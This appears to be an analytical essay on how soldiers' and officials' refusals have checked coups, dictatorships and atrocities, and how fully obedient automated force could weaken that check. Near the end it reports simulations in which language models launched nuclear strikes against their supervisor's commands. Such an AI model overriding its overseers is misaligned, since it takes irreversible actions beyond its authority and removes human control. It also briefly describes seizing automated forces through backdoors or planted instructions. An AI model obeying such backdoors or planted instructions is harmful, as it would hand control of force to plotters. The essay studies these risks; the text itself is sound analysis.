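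In Moscow in August 1991, the hardliners who had detained Gorbachev controlled the army, the KGB and the interior ministry, at least on paper. They put tanks on the streets but failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, who climbed onto one of the tanks and called for resistance. State television showed this. The plotters' nominal leader, Gennady Yanayev, gave a press conference that evening, and his hands shook. Officers watching had little reason to think the outcome was settled.

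Commanders of the KGB's elite Alpha unit studied the parliament building and warned that an assault would kill many people. Accounts differ on whether they refused a final order or never received one. The head of the air force urged the defence minister to withdraw, and other generals kept in touch with both sides. The minister ordered the troops out on 21 August.

### South Korea, December 2024

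Courts have examined South Korea's martial law in far more detail than was possible for the earlier cases. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared it at 10.27 p.m. on 3 December 2024, and the National Assembly voted to lift it at 1.02 a.m. The Constitutional Court, which removed him in April 2025, found that in between he had told the army's Special Warfare Command to break down the Assembly's doors and drag out the people inside. The judges concluded that lawmakers could vote so quickly only because of public resistance and "the passive execution of duties by the military and police" (translated in Korea Pro's *Full text*, 2025).

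Won (2025), in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, identifies many of the people who were passive or refused. The table sets her account beside what courts found:

| Order | Who resisted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Let helicopters carrying troops cross Seoul | Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused three times because nobody would explain the flights | The helicopters arrived about 40 minutes late |
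| Remove lawmakers from the Assembly | Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki responded passively | Soldiers broke in but did not stop the vote |
| Seize the election commission's servers | Seven legal officers of the Defense Counterintelligence Command objected | Troops still entered the commission, took staff's phones and recorded its computer systems |
| Prepare the Army's 1st Corps for martial law | Its legal director, Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, called the order illegal | The 1st Corps sent no troops, but other corps did |
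| Help to find and arrest politicians | Hong Jang-won, a deputy head of the intelligence service, did not carry out the order | The arrests did not take place |

The helicopters landed 82 minutes before the vote. Without the colonel's refusals, the soldiers would have had about two hours. That might have been enough time to keep out the lawmakers who climbed over walls to reach the chamber, though the soldiers would still have needed to use force against the many people in the building.

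Most of these refusers were colonels and lieutenant colonels. Their generals mostly obeyed and passed the orders down, although Forethought credits commanders with refusing. A brigade commander testified that the head of the Special Warfare Command, Kwak Jong-keun, telephoned him between 12.50 and 1 a.m. with the president's instruction to drag lawmakers out, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*. Kwak later gave evidence against Yoon. In September 2026 a court sentenced him to nine years in prison and four other commanders to between ten and 18 years, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026).

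The police were divided in a similar way. Won credits their chief, Cho Ji-ho, with not cooperating when Yoon wanted him to arrest lawmakers. But Cho sent hundreds of officers to the Assembly, and a court sentenced him to 12 years in prison. Some weeks after that deployment, the presidential guards helped Yoon resist arrest. This resistance was one of the acts behind Yoon's seven-year sentence, described in the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026).

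No soldier fired a shot that night, and Won says they were trying to avoid violence. Yoon's side may deserve part of the credit. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* says that the court that sentenced him to life in prison in February 2026 took into account efforts to limit live ammunition and direct force. Soldiers whose superiors have restricted their weapons have fewer chances to refuse to shoot. The court's judgment isn't final, and the appeal court plans to rule on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

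Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command, the best-known refuser, is now on trial. He received an order to remove lawmakers and told the units behind him not to cross Seogang Bridge, which leads to the Assembly's island. The defence ministry decorated him in 2025. But Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops* reports evidence that he first told the units waiting at the bridge to leave their firearms in the vehicles, take their batons and remove people from the building. He did not tell them to stand by until around 1 a.m.

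One special prosecutor concluded that Cho had refused the order and declined to charge him. The broadcaster SBS reports that a second indicted him in August 2026, arguing that he cooperated until the Assembly had voted and then changed sides. His lawyers say he did in effect refuse. According to the news site OhmyNews, the presiding judge asked at the first hearing, on 12 November, why Cho thought citizens were blocking the doors against his soldiers. His lawyer answered that the situation had been hard to judge.

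Cho's countermand and the vote came within minutes of each other, so a small error in the timing could change how we see him. If he acted before the vote, he is a good example of an officer who refused at some risk, but if he acted after it, he behaved like the officers in Singh's theory, who wait until they know who has won. In that case, his countermand probably had little effect on the vote but a larger one on what followed, since Yoon might have tried again if the units had kept advancing.

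In all four failed seizures, someone with a good claim to authority told soldiers or officials not to cooperate. Germany's elected government did so from outside Berlin, de Gaulle and Yeltsin did so in broadcasts, and South Korea's National Assembly voted to lift martial law. People who refused to cooperate could therefore see themselves as obeying a legitimate authority. But such votes don't always work. In 1952 President Syngman Rhee ignored a similar vote by the Assembly, and he stayed in power until 1960.

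### Keeping power

A ruler who already governs gives orders that look lawful, and his opponents usually have no rival government for soldiers to obey. Whether the army obeys him matters mainly in crises that the police can't contain, which most dictators never face.

### Reserve Police Battalion 101

Orders to commit mass killing ought to provoke the most refusals. *Ordinary Men* (1992), by Christopher Browning, is the best-known study of whether they do. It follows a battalion of about 500 reserve policemen from Hamburg, most of them middle-aged working-class men whom the army considered too old for the front. Browning relied on interrogations of 210 of the men, which West German prosecutors conducted in the 1960s and early 1970s.

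On 13 July 1942 the battalion's commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, gathered his men outside the Polish village of Józefów. He told them, with tears in his eyes, that they had to round up the village's Jews, send the men of working age to a labour camp and shoot everybody else. He then offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward. The others killed some 1,500 people that day.

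More men dropped out once the shooting started. Some asked their sergeants for other duties, and others hid or deliberately missed. Browning estimates that between 10 and 20 percent of the men assigned to the firing squads got out of killing, so at least 80 percent continued. By late 1943 the battalion had shot at least 38,000 Jews and put 45,000 more on trains to the Treblinka death camp.

The men who refused suffered little for it. Lieutenant Heinz Buchmann told his superiors he would not take part in shooting defenceless women and children. They gave him other work and later granted his request for a transfer home. Browning writes that in decades of post-war trials, no defendant or lawyer could document a case in which refusing to kill unarmed civilians had led to severe punishment. Some men may still have feared punishment, but at Józefów their commander had told them they could decline.

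Browning explains the policemen's obedience mainly by conformity. Men who stepped out left an unpleasant job to their comrades, and they usually said they were too weak, not that the killing was wrong. Habit and division of labour later made the killing easier. In later massacres, auxiliaries recruited from Soviet prisoners of war did much of the shooting, and the policemen only had to round people up.

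Refusal had so little effect because the remaining shooters could do the refusers' share of the killing. If one in five members of a firing squad drops out, the other four each have to kill 25 percent more people. Each refuser avoided becoming a murderer, but the victims still died. A similar share of absentees could have made a coup fail if it included the unit assigned to seize the radio station.

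Daniel Goldhagen used the same records in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) and reached a different conclusion. He argues that German culture had long contained an "eliminationist" antisemitism, and that most of the killers thought killing Jews was right. He points to men who volunteered for searches, tormented their victims before shooting them, and took photographs as mementos. He thinks the chance to decline makes the policemen's guilt clearer, because men who could have refused but took part probably consented. He also distrusts their postwar claims of reluctance, because they had strong reason to lie.

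Browning replied that a historian who discards all testimony about reluctance will find only evidence of eagerness, whatever the men actually felt. He also pointed out that Germans in the same period killed large numbers of Soviet prisoners and disabled Germans, killings that hatred of Jews can't explain. He doesn't deny that antisemitism mattered, and his own evidence includes enthusiastic killers.

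Browning and Goldhagen agree that the men could have refused and that few did. They disagree about how far this applies elsewhere. If Goldhagen is right, a ruler needs a population that already hates the victims, and not every ruler has one. If Browning is right, a ruler could use almost any battalion, though the men Browning studied had lived under nine years of Nazi propaganda.

### Rwanda and how few killers are needed

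In Rwanda, far more people took part. Over about a hundred days from April 1994, soldiers, militiamen and civilians from the Hutu majority killed at least half a million Tutsi. Scott Straus, in *The Order of Genocide* (2006), estimates that 175,000 to 210,000 people joined in the violence, about one in six or seven adult Hutu men. Few of the roughly 200 convicted perpetrators he interviewed described a long-standing hatred of Tutsi. They spoke more often of pressure from other Hutu, who threatened or fined men who stayed at home, and of fear and anger after the president's assassination during a civil war. Prisoners have reasons to blame pressure, as Browning's policemen did, but Straus also found that many had got on well with Tutsi neighbours or relatives.

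Jean-Baptiste Habyalimana, the Tutsi prefect of Butare in southern Rwanda, kept most of the prefecture calm for about two weeks. His resistance delayed the killing and gave some people time to flee, but it lasted only until the government replaced him. The interim president gave a speech in Butare urging people to "work", and large massacres followed within days.

Benjamin Valentino argues in *Final Solutions* (2004) that mass killing, which he defines as the intentional killing of at least 50,000 noncombatants within five years, doesn't require wide participation. He traces mass killings to small groups of leaders who see killing as a way to achieve their goals. These leaders need some armed, organised men to do it and a public that doesn't interfere, but they don't need the public's enthusiasm.

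The number of deaths per perpetrator supports him. Rwanda had 200,000 perpetrators and 500,000 victims, or two or three deaths for each perpetrator. Battalion 101 shot or deported about 166 people for each of its members, although others killed the people it sent to Treblinka. Straus's evidence also supports him, since a small minority of Rwanda's perpetrators, many of them with guns, did most of the killing.

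### Italian officers and the T4 killings

Italy was Germany's ally, but its army protected Jews in the parts of Croatia, Greece and France that it occupied. In August 1942 Germany asked Italy to hand over the Jews in its Croatian zone, and Mussolini wrote on the request that he had no objection. Italian generals and diplomats then stalled, saying they needed a census and had to establish who was entitled to Italian citizenship. They interned some 3,000 Jews but did not surrender them. Jonathan Steinberg tells the story in *All or Nothing* (1990).

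The delay lasted until Italy surrendered in September 1943. Most of the internees then on the island of Rab escaped to areas held by Yugoslav partisans, but the Germans deported about 200 who had stayed behind. In south-eastern France, German units moved in as the Italians left and began hunting the Jews who had taken refuge there. Slow compliance therefore saved lives where the victims had somewhere to go when the delay ended.

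Historians disagree about why the officers were unwilling to hand these people over to an overbearing ally. Steinberg emphasises the officers' humanity and their contempt for German methods, whereas Davide Rodogno, in *Fascism's European Empire*, puts more weight on prestige and political calculation. The officers were not generally unwilling to harm civilians. Their army burned villages and shot hostages in Yugoslavia, and well over a thousand Slovene and Croat civilians died in its camp on Rab.

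The protests against the T4 programme, in which German doctors gassed disabled patients, came mostly from people outside the programme. Families received false death notices, and rumours spread around the killing centres. Lothar Kreyssig, a judge responsible for some of the patients, forbade hospitals to transfer them, and the justice ministry forced him to retire. The psychiatrist Gottfried Ewald refused to help select victims and kept his post. On 3 August 1941 Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, condemned the killings in a sermon that people copied and passed around the country. Hitler stopped the gassings on 24 August.

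By the time Hitler halted the T4 gassings, the programme had killed more than 70,000 people, about the number its planners had aimed for, so some historians doubt that the protests were decisive. Doctors and nurses went on murdering patients with drugs and starvation, and many more people died this way than in the programme's gas chambers. About a hundred of the T4 staff went to occupied Poland, where they helped run the camps at Bełżec, Sobibór and Treblinka. Protest forced the regime to be more discreet about killing German patients, who had relatives in every town, but it did not protect the Jews whom the same men killed next.

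### How strong the check is for each act

The need for human enforcers most constrains someone trying to seize power when they need many units to move quickly while a rival authority can still speak to those units. It is a weak constraint on a small group that can capture the command posts before most soldiers hear of the coup, and about half of all coup attempts succeed. The failed attempts in Berlin, Algiers, Moscow and Seoul are famous because they failed, so they are not a representative sample. Civilians also did more than soldiers to defeat the one in Berlin.

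The need for human enforcers has been a moderate but intermittent check on rulers trying to keep power. It worked in roughly half of the crises that reached the army, the largest set of comparable cases, and was much weaker on ordinary days.

The need for human enforcers has been a weak constraint on atrocities. Reluctant men could usually step aside, and others did the killing. The cases where refusal made a difference mostly involved victims with influential protectors or refusers with a separate chain of command, and refusal tended to delay or relocate the killing more than prevent it. This judgement rests on fewer cases than those about seizing and keeping power, since most of the detailed evidence comes from Rwanda and from Nazi Germany and its allies. It also leaves out any massacre that a leader considered but dropped because he doubted anyone would carry it out.

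## How much automated force would change

If soldiers' refusals have decided only a few crises, a ruler might gain little from machines that can't refuse. Two rough calculations illustrate how much he would gain. Both assume fully automated force, meaning machines that do the enforcers' work, obey every order and leave nobody in a position to refuse. No government had such a force in 2026. The AI systems that Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) examined in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, such as licence-plate readers in the United States and facial recognition vans in Britain, still passed their results to human police, soldiers or officials.

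### How much longer regimes might last

If a dictatorship has the same chance of ending every year, the median of 14 years that Geddes and colleagues found for autocratic regimes implies a yearly risk of about 5 percent, and an average duration of 20 years. Their 280 regimes governed for a total of 4,587 country-years. The rate would have been 6.1 percent if every regime had ended, but some were still in power when the data stopped, so 5 percent looks about right.

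If a share s of these endings happens only because enforcers refuse orders or revolt, obedient machines would prevent only those endings. The yearly risk would fall to 5 percent × (1 − s), and the average life of a regime would rise to 20/(1 − s) years. The shares in the table come from data on how leaders lost power, which only roughly match how regimes end.

| Endings that machines would prevent | s | Average life | Chance of lasting 50 years |
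|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20 years | 8% |
| Nonviolent mass protests | 7% | 21.5 years | 9% |
| Coups and revolts, at their rate shortly before 2012 | 20% | 25 years | 13% |
| Coups and nonviolent protests, 1950–2012 | 40% | 33 years | 22% |
| Removals by insiders, as a share of forced exits only | 70% | 67 years | 47% |

How much automated force would change depends mostly on whether coups are included. An officer who overthrows his ruler has failed him as an enforcer, and a ruler guarded by machines would have fewer officers to fear. But 70 percent is almost certainly too high a figure for regimes, since many coups leave the regime in place and Svolik counted only forced exits.

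The 7 percent figure is probably too low, because enforcers also matter in endings that look peaceful. Augusto Pinochet of Chile lost a plebiscite on his rule in October 1988. He reportedly asked the other commanders for emergency powers that night, and the head of the air force, Fernando Matthei, refused. A dataset would record that this regime lost a vote, but Pinochet might have ignored the result if the other commanders had backed him.

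The formula also assumes that a ruler who escapes one danger is no more exposed to the others than before. If he was facing a coup because he had run out of money, he may fall in some other way a year later, and the machines will have extended his rule by much less than the table suggests.

The benefit also depends on how secure a regime already is. Geddes and colleagues put the yearly risk of ending at about 2 percent for monarchies and 13 percent for military dictatorships. If automated force prevented 40 percent of endings in both, the average monarchy would last 33 years longer and the average military dictatorship only five. But secure monarchies probably owe some of their security to loyal forces, so automated force may prevent a smaller share of their endings.

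### Forty crises with obedient forces

The other calculation covers only crises in which a ruler needed his army against a peaceful crowd. Of the 40 armies in Croissant and colleagues' data, 19 fired on the protesters and 21 did not. The assumption is that the 21 rulers whose armies held back had commanded machines instead, and had fared as well as the rulers whose armies fired.

Among the 19 that fired, 12 rulers (63 percent) lost office within a year and five countries (26 percent) became democracies within three. Applying those rates to the other 21 cases gives about 13 fallen rulers instead of 19, and five or six new democracies instead of 14. Across all 40 crises, obedient machines would thus have reduced the number of fallen rulers only from 31 to about 25, but nearly halved democratic transitions, from 19 to 10 or 11.

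This could exaggerate the effect, because the regimes whose armies refused may have been weaker to begin with. Croissant and colleagues regard sustained mass protest as itself a sign of weakness, and generals who stood aside may have seen more signs of weakness than generals who fired. If half of the 21 regimes would have had the same outcome whatever their forces did, about 28 rulers would have fallen and about 15 countries would have become democracies.

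The estimate could also be too low, because soldiers who fire on the first day may stop later. The army fired in 19 cases. In five of them, including Iran and Libya, it later failed the ruler, and all five rulers fell. Two of these five countries, Venezuela and Mali, then became democracies. If machines had saved all five rulers, only seven of the 19 would have lost office, and only three of their countries would have become democracies.

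| Assumption | Rulers out within a year | Democracies within three years |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 31 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Half of the 21 regimes would have gone the same way regardless | about 28 | about 15 |
| All 21 fare like those whose armies fired | about 25 | 10 or 11 |
| Forces also never desert later, which saves the five rulers | about 15 | about 6 |

The last row is an extreme case. The Shah had already left Iran when his generals gave up, and Muammar Gaddafi was under attack from NATO aircraft as well as his own people.

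Even in that row, about 15 rulers fall. Some rulers who fell after a crackdown lost their posts to colleagues, as Władysław Gomułka did in Poland. Greece's dictator, George Papadopoulos, crushed a student uprising in November 1973 and lost power to fellow officers eight days later. Machines might have protected him from those officers if he had controlled them personally, but they might have helped to remove him if the army's commanders had controlled them.

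### Whether rare moments matter

Up to 2010, dictatorships faced 32 of these crises in 4,587 country-years, or one every 143 country-years. Armies refused in 17 of them. If a dictatorship has a 5 percent chance of ending each year, about 230 regimes would have ended over the same period. Even if all 17 refusals had ended a regime, they would account for only about 7 percent of those endings. Sceptics can reasonably conclude that automating the army would leave most dictatorships much as they are.

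But how often refusals happen is a poor guide to how much they matter. If obedient machines had produced the outcomes in the third row of the table, they would have saved about one ruler every 11 or 12 years between 1946 and 2014 and prevented about one democratic transition every eight years. Armies refused and democracy followed in countries including Indonesia, Bangladesh, the Philippines and South Korea, which together had roughly 400 million people at the time. If its risk of ending stays constant, a regime that survives its crisis will last another 20 years on average, so each refusal that decides a crisis may spare a country about two decades under that regime.

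Some of those people would have been free of their rulers anyway. Indonesia's President Suharto resigned in 1998 during a financial collapse, and his ministers were abandoning him too. The value of refusal therefore depends on how many crises were close enough for the troops to decide. Under the first two assumptions in the table, the troops decided whether the ruler survived in about three to six of 40 crises.

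Rare refusals may also matter more when a country has few other ways to remove a ruler. A dictator who allows elections may lose one, and a party can replace its leader. Where one man has abolished elections and subdued his party, disobedient troops may be one of the few ways left to remove him before he dies. Automated force would therefore probably do the most harm under rulers whom other institutions constrain least, even if those rulers seldom face crowds of protesters.

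### Orders that rulers now withhold

Both calculations use crises that happened, so they miss any restraint that comes from a government's fear that its forces will refuse orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways security forces limit a government. They can refuse particular orders, and the government can't do too much harm to the part of the population they come from, because the forces might overthrow it or let others do so. Automating the forces weakens both limits.

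In the invented example of five rulers deciding whether to crack down, two conceded because paying their reluctant troops enough would have cost more than the concession. If all five had machines that were certain to obey, and using them cost less than the 15 a concession would cost, all five would crack down. A researcher measuring refusals would see only a drop from 5 percent to zero, although crackdowns had risen from three to five.

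There is little evidence that rulers have held back because they doubted their troops, and Leipzig in 1989 is still one of the better examples. But automation could change a ruler's choices even if he isn't thinking of his soldiers' consciences, because a crackdown by machines would risk no officers' lives and leave no angry conscripts. A commenter on Roff's post on Duck of Minerva suggested that riot-control robots could suppress protests without producing powerful symbols for the protesters. Police who aren't afraid of injury can also wait longer before using lethal force.

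Automation might also make some repression less deadly. A ruler who trusted his machines wouldn't need the rival, badly informed agencies that Greitens blames for much of the killing. He could run a single well-informed agency and arrest opponents selectively. That would spare lives, but it would also mean fewer mistakes that could provoke an uprising.

*Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before protesters could put pressure on anybody. Fewer crises would then reach the army, so its obedience would matter less. The people who decide how the state uses its information would still have some power to refuse.

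### Spoils and coups

A ruler who needs fewer enforcers can also spend less on them or pay each one more. The ruler in the earlier example had $600 million to spend on 60,000 security officers. If machines let 3,000 operators do the same work, he could pay each of them the same $10,000 and keep $570 million, or spend the whole sum and pay each of them $200,000. Roff expected automated violence to let rulers intimidate even their closest supporters instead of rewarding them.

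The public wouldn't necessarily lose from this, since it never received the money. But a ruler who needs many supporters sometimes wins back wavering ones by sharing power more widely, and some of these supporters want policies that also help other people. A ruler who no longer needs their support has less reason to bargain with them.

A dictator with automated forces would still have reason to fear whoever controls the machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that an automated army and police force could cement a dictator's power, but that automated armies could also make coups more likely. Plotters might take over the AI through political subversion, backdoors, instructions planted by insiders or a cyberattack. Forethought's report on coups adds that one person could then seize power without persuading any soldiers.

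The net effect on a ruler's safety is therefore uncertain. Suppose machines prevent 40 percent of regime endings, cutting a regime's yearly risk of falling from 5 to 3 percent, but create a new 1 percent yearly risk that somebody else takes control of them. The regime would last 25 years on average, instead of 33 without the new risk. If the new risk were 2 percent, the regime would last no longer than it would without the machines. The public might gain nothing either way, because whoever took over would inherit an army that always obeyed.

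*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure. It reasons that AI agents cross borders easily and that a state can't deter them as it deters people, because it can't put them on trial or in prison. It concludes that machines have no loyalty in the human sense. It adds that AI would put citizens out of work and leave more of them disaffected.

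This argument applies better to AI agents on the internet than to police robots. A ruler threatens conscripts with prison because he can't rewrite their motives, but he can replace a machine's software or switch the machine off. Losing control of AI is a separate danger, and it could bring down a ruler without helping the people he governs. The growing number of disaffected citizens could matter more, but only if they could still threaten a government whose forces never refused to fire.

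### What stable democracies could lose

The calculations so far concern countries that are already dictatorships. Democracies have more to lose, but history is a weaker guide to how much. *Is democracy in danger?* (2021) estimates that the risk of democratic breakdown in the United States is extremely low, far lower than in any democracy that has failed. But the estimate relies on data from a time when anyone who wanted to overturn a democracy needed people to carry out their orders.

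A simple example shows why that could matter. Suppose that a leader tries to seize permanent power once in a hundred years on average, and that nine in ten attempts fail because people refuse to help. The yearly risk of breakdown is then 0.1 percent, and the democracy has a 90 percent chance of lasting a century. If machines obeyed every such leader, the yearly risk would be 1 percent and the chance of lasting a century 37 percent. The democracy's expected life would fall from 1,000 years to 100, a much larger change than in the earlier example, where a dictatorship that avoided 40 percent of endings lasted two thirds longer.

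Nobody knows how many attempts to seize power enforcers have prevented by refusing to take part. Rich, stable democracies have seen very few attempts, and most would-be plotters may have given up before telling anyone. In Seoul in 2024, citizens and lawmakers also obstructed the president's attempt to impose martial law. Obedient machines would add less to the power of an elected leader who moves by small, arguably lawful steps than to that of one who seizes power by force.

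The danger could begin well before anyone builds robot soldiers. Sania and colleagues found that systems used by democracies and autocracies share some features, including administrative data that police can turn against political opponents and human oversight that fails because users don't comply with it. Systems that executives run through security and military institutions often escape formal oversight altogether. Forethought's policy paper argues that governments have had to work through large numbers of officials, some of whom deliberately delay unlawful orders, and that AI could remove this obstacle across a whole administration.

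### Where rulers would still need people

Sceptics can answer that most causes of regime breakdown have nothing to do with disobedient soldiers. Djuve and colleagues find, in data going back to 1789, that low income and slow or negative growth predict regime breakdown. *Democracy by Mistake* (2020) concludes that rulers' deliberate decisions to share or give up power help explain at most about a third of democratisations since 1800, and it emphasises rulers' errors. Rulers with robots will presumably still make errors, and they will still die and sometimes lose wars.

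The first calculation already allows for this, because it leaves the remaining share of endings unchanged. But some of those endings depend partly on what soldiers do. Djuve and colleagues find that low income is strongly related to breakdown through popular uprisings, during which an army's choice can matter. Bashar al-Assad's soldiers went home in 2024 partly because their pay was worth so little. Machines don't need wages, but buying and running them takes money, parts and power, so the poorest rulers might not be able to afford them.

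A reliable army also helps a ruler survive some mistakes. Ferdinand Marcos made a mistake by calling an early election in 1986, but he might have stayed in power if his marines had fired. Argentina's generals would have lost the political benefits of the Falklands War whatever their police did, but they might have held on to power longer with forces they could trust completely. Police robots can't save a ruler who starts a war and loses the capital to a foreign army.

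The effect on succession is harder to judge. If the machines obey one man, his death may leave nobody authorised to command them, and his heirs may fight over the controls. If they obey whoever holds his office, his successor controls them from the first day without having to win over any generals. Caplan's expectation that totalitarian systems soften under new leaders would still apply, because the new leader could be a sceptic himself, and the machines would enforce his reforms just as they had enforced his predecessor's terror.

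Even if robots replaced every soldier, workers and banks could still stop a tyrant by refusing to cooperate, as strikers and the central bank did when they defeated Wolfgang Kapp's coup in 1920. Armed robots can't run a bank or an oil well. This check would weaken only if AI also replaced the workers, which Forethought expects could make strikes ineffective.

Machines would also need people to run and repair them, at least at first. The commenter on Roff's post accepted this but argued that it wouldn't restrain a ruler much. Remote operators could be fewer than the police they replaced, and a ruler could gather them in a few buildings where supervisors would have digital records of everything they did. A handful of armed loyalists could watch many unarmed operators, who would never face the crowd in person.

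A small staff is easier to watch and to bribe, but each member is also harder to replace. Working in one place would also help the staff act together, as it helps the courtiers in Myerson's model. If 3,000 operators run the whole police force and 300 engineers keep it working, a walkout by the engineers could disarm the government within weeks. That would do far more damage to a ruler than the computer operators' walkout did to Marcos in 1986, but the engineers would have to be willing to risk it.

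### Machines that could refuse

Designers could build machines to refuse some orders. Forethought's policy paper discusses "law-following AI", which would obey the law and not just its instructions. It also suggests requiring several people to authorise a use of force, capping how much autonomous force any one person can command, and restricting where the machines can operate. Military AI systems have so far followed instructions and left human operators to judge whether those instructions were legal, according to Forethought's report on coups.

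A machine that refused could be a stronger check than a reluctant soldier. Suppose 100 units of human soldiers receive an order to kill civilians, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of refusing. About 20 units will refuse and the other 80 will do the killing, much as the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 did. If the units are instead machines running the same software, with the same 20 percent chance of refusing, they will all obey or all refuse. There is an 80 percent chance that every unit takes part in the killing, and a 20 percent chance that the order fails completely because no unit is left to replace those that refused.

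Law-following machines would protect people much better in a democracy than in a dictatorship. A dictator can usually change the law, and he chooses the software. Marcos ruled under martial law for years, so such a machine might have obeyed him. Even in a democracy, it would be hard to specify what the machines should do when a president and a parliament disagree about which orders are legal. Forethought warns that leaders could use AI advisers to write justifications that would persuade the machines to help with a coup, and that a country at war might deploy machines before anybody had settled these questions. In its policy paper, Forethought notes that the only American rules specific to autonomous weapons are in a defence department directive, which the government could rescind at any time.

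Machines may also disobey in ways nobody wants, so their disobedience would protect against tyranny only if they refused the orders that should be refused. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulations in which language models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands.

Outsiders would also find it hard to know which orders a machine would refuse. Fujimoto and Benz cite a treaty that banned one Soviet missile but allowed another that looked identical from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, but no comparable test shows how an AI system will behave before it does harm. This matters because people decide whether to march, and officers whether to join a coup, partly by guessing what the troops will do. Soldiers give some clues by talking to their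 families or climbing out of their vehicles to greet a crowd.

Forethought is more hopeful about auditing, because AI systems leave records that other AI systems can search for suspicious behaviour, whereas human soldiers leave no record of their thoughts. But those records would help the public only if the auditors were independent of the leader whose orders they were checking and somebody could still act on what they found.
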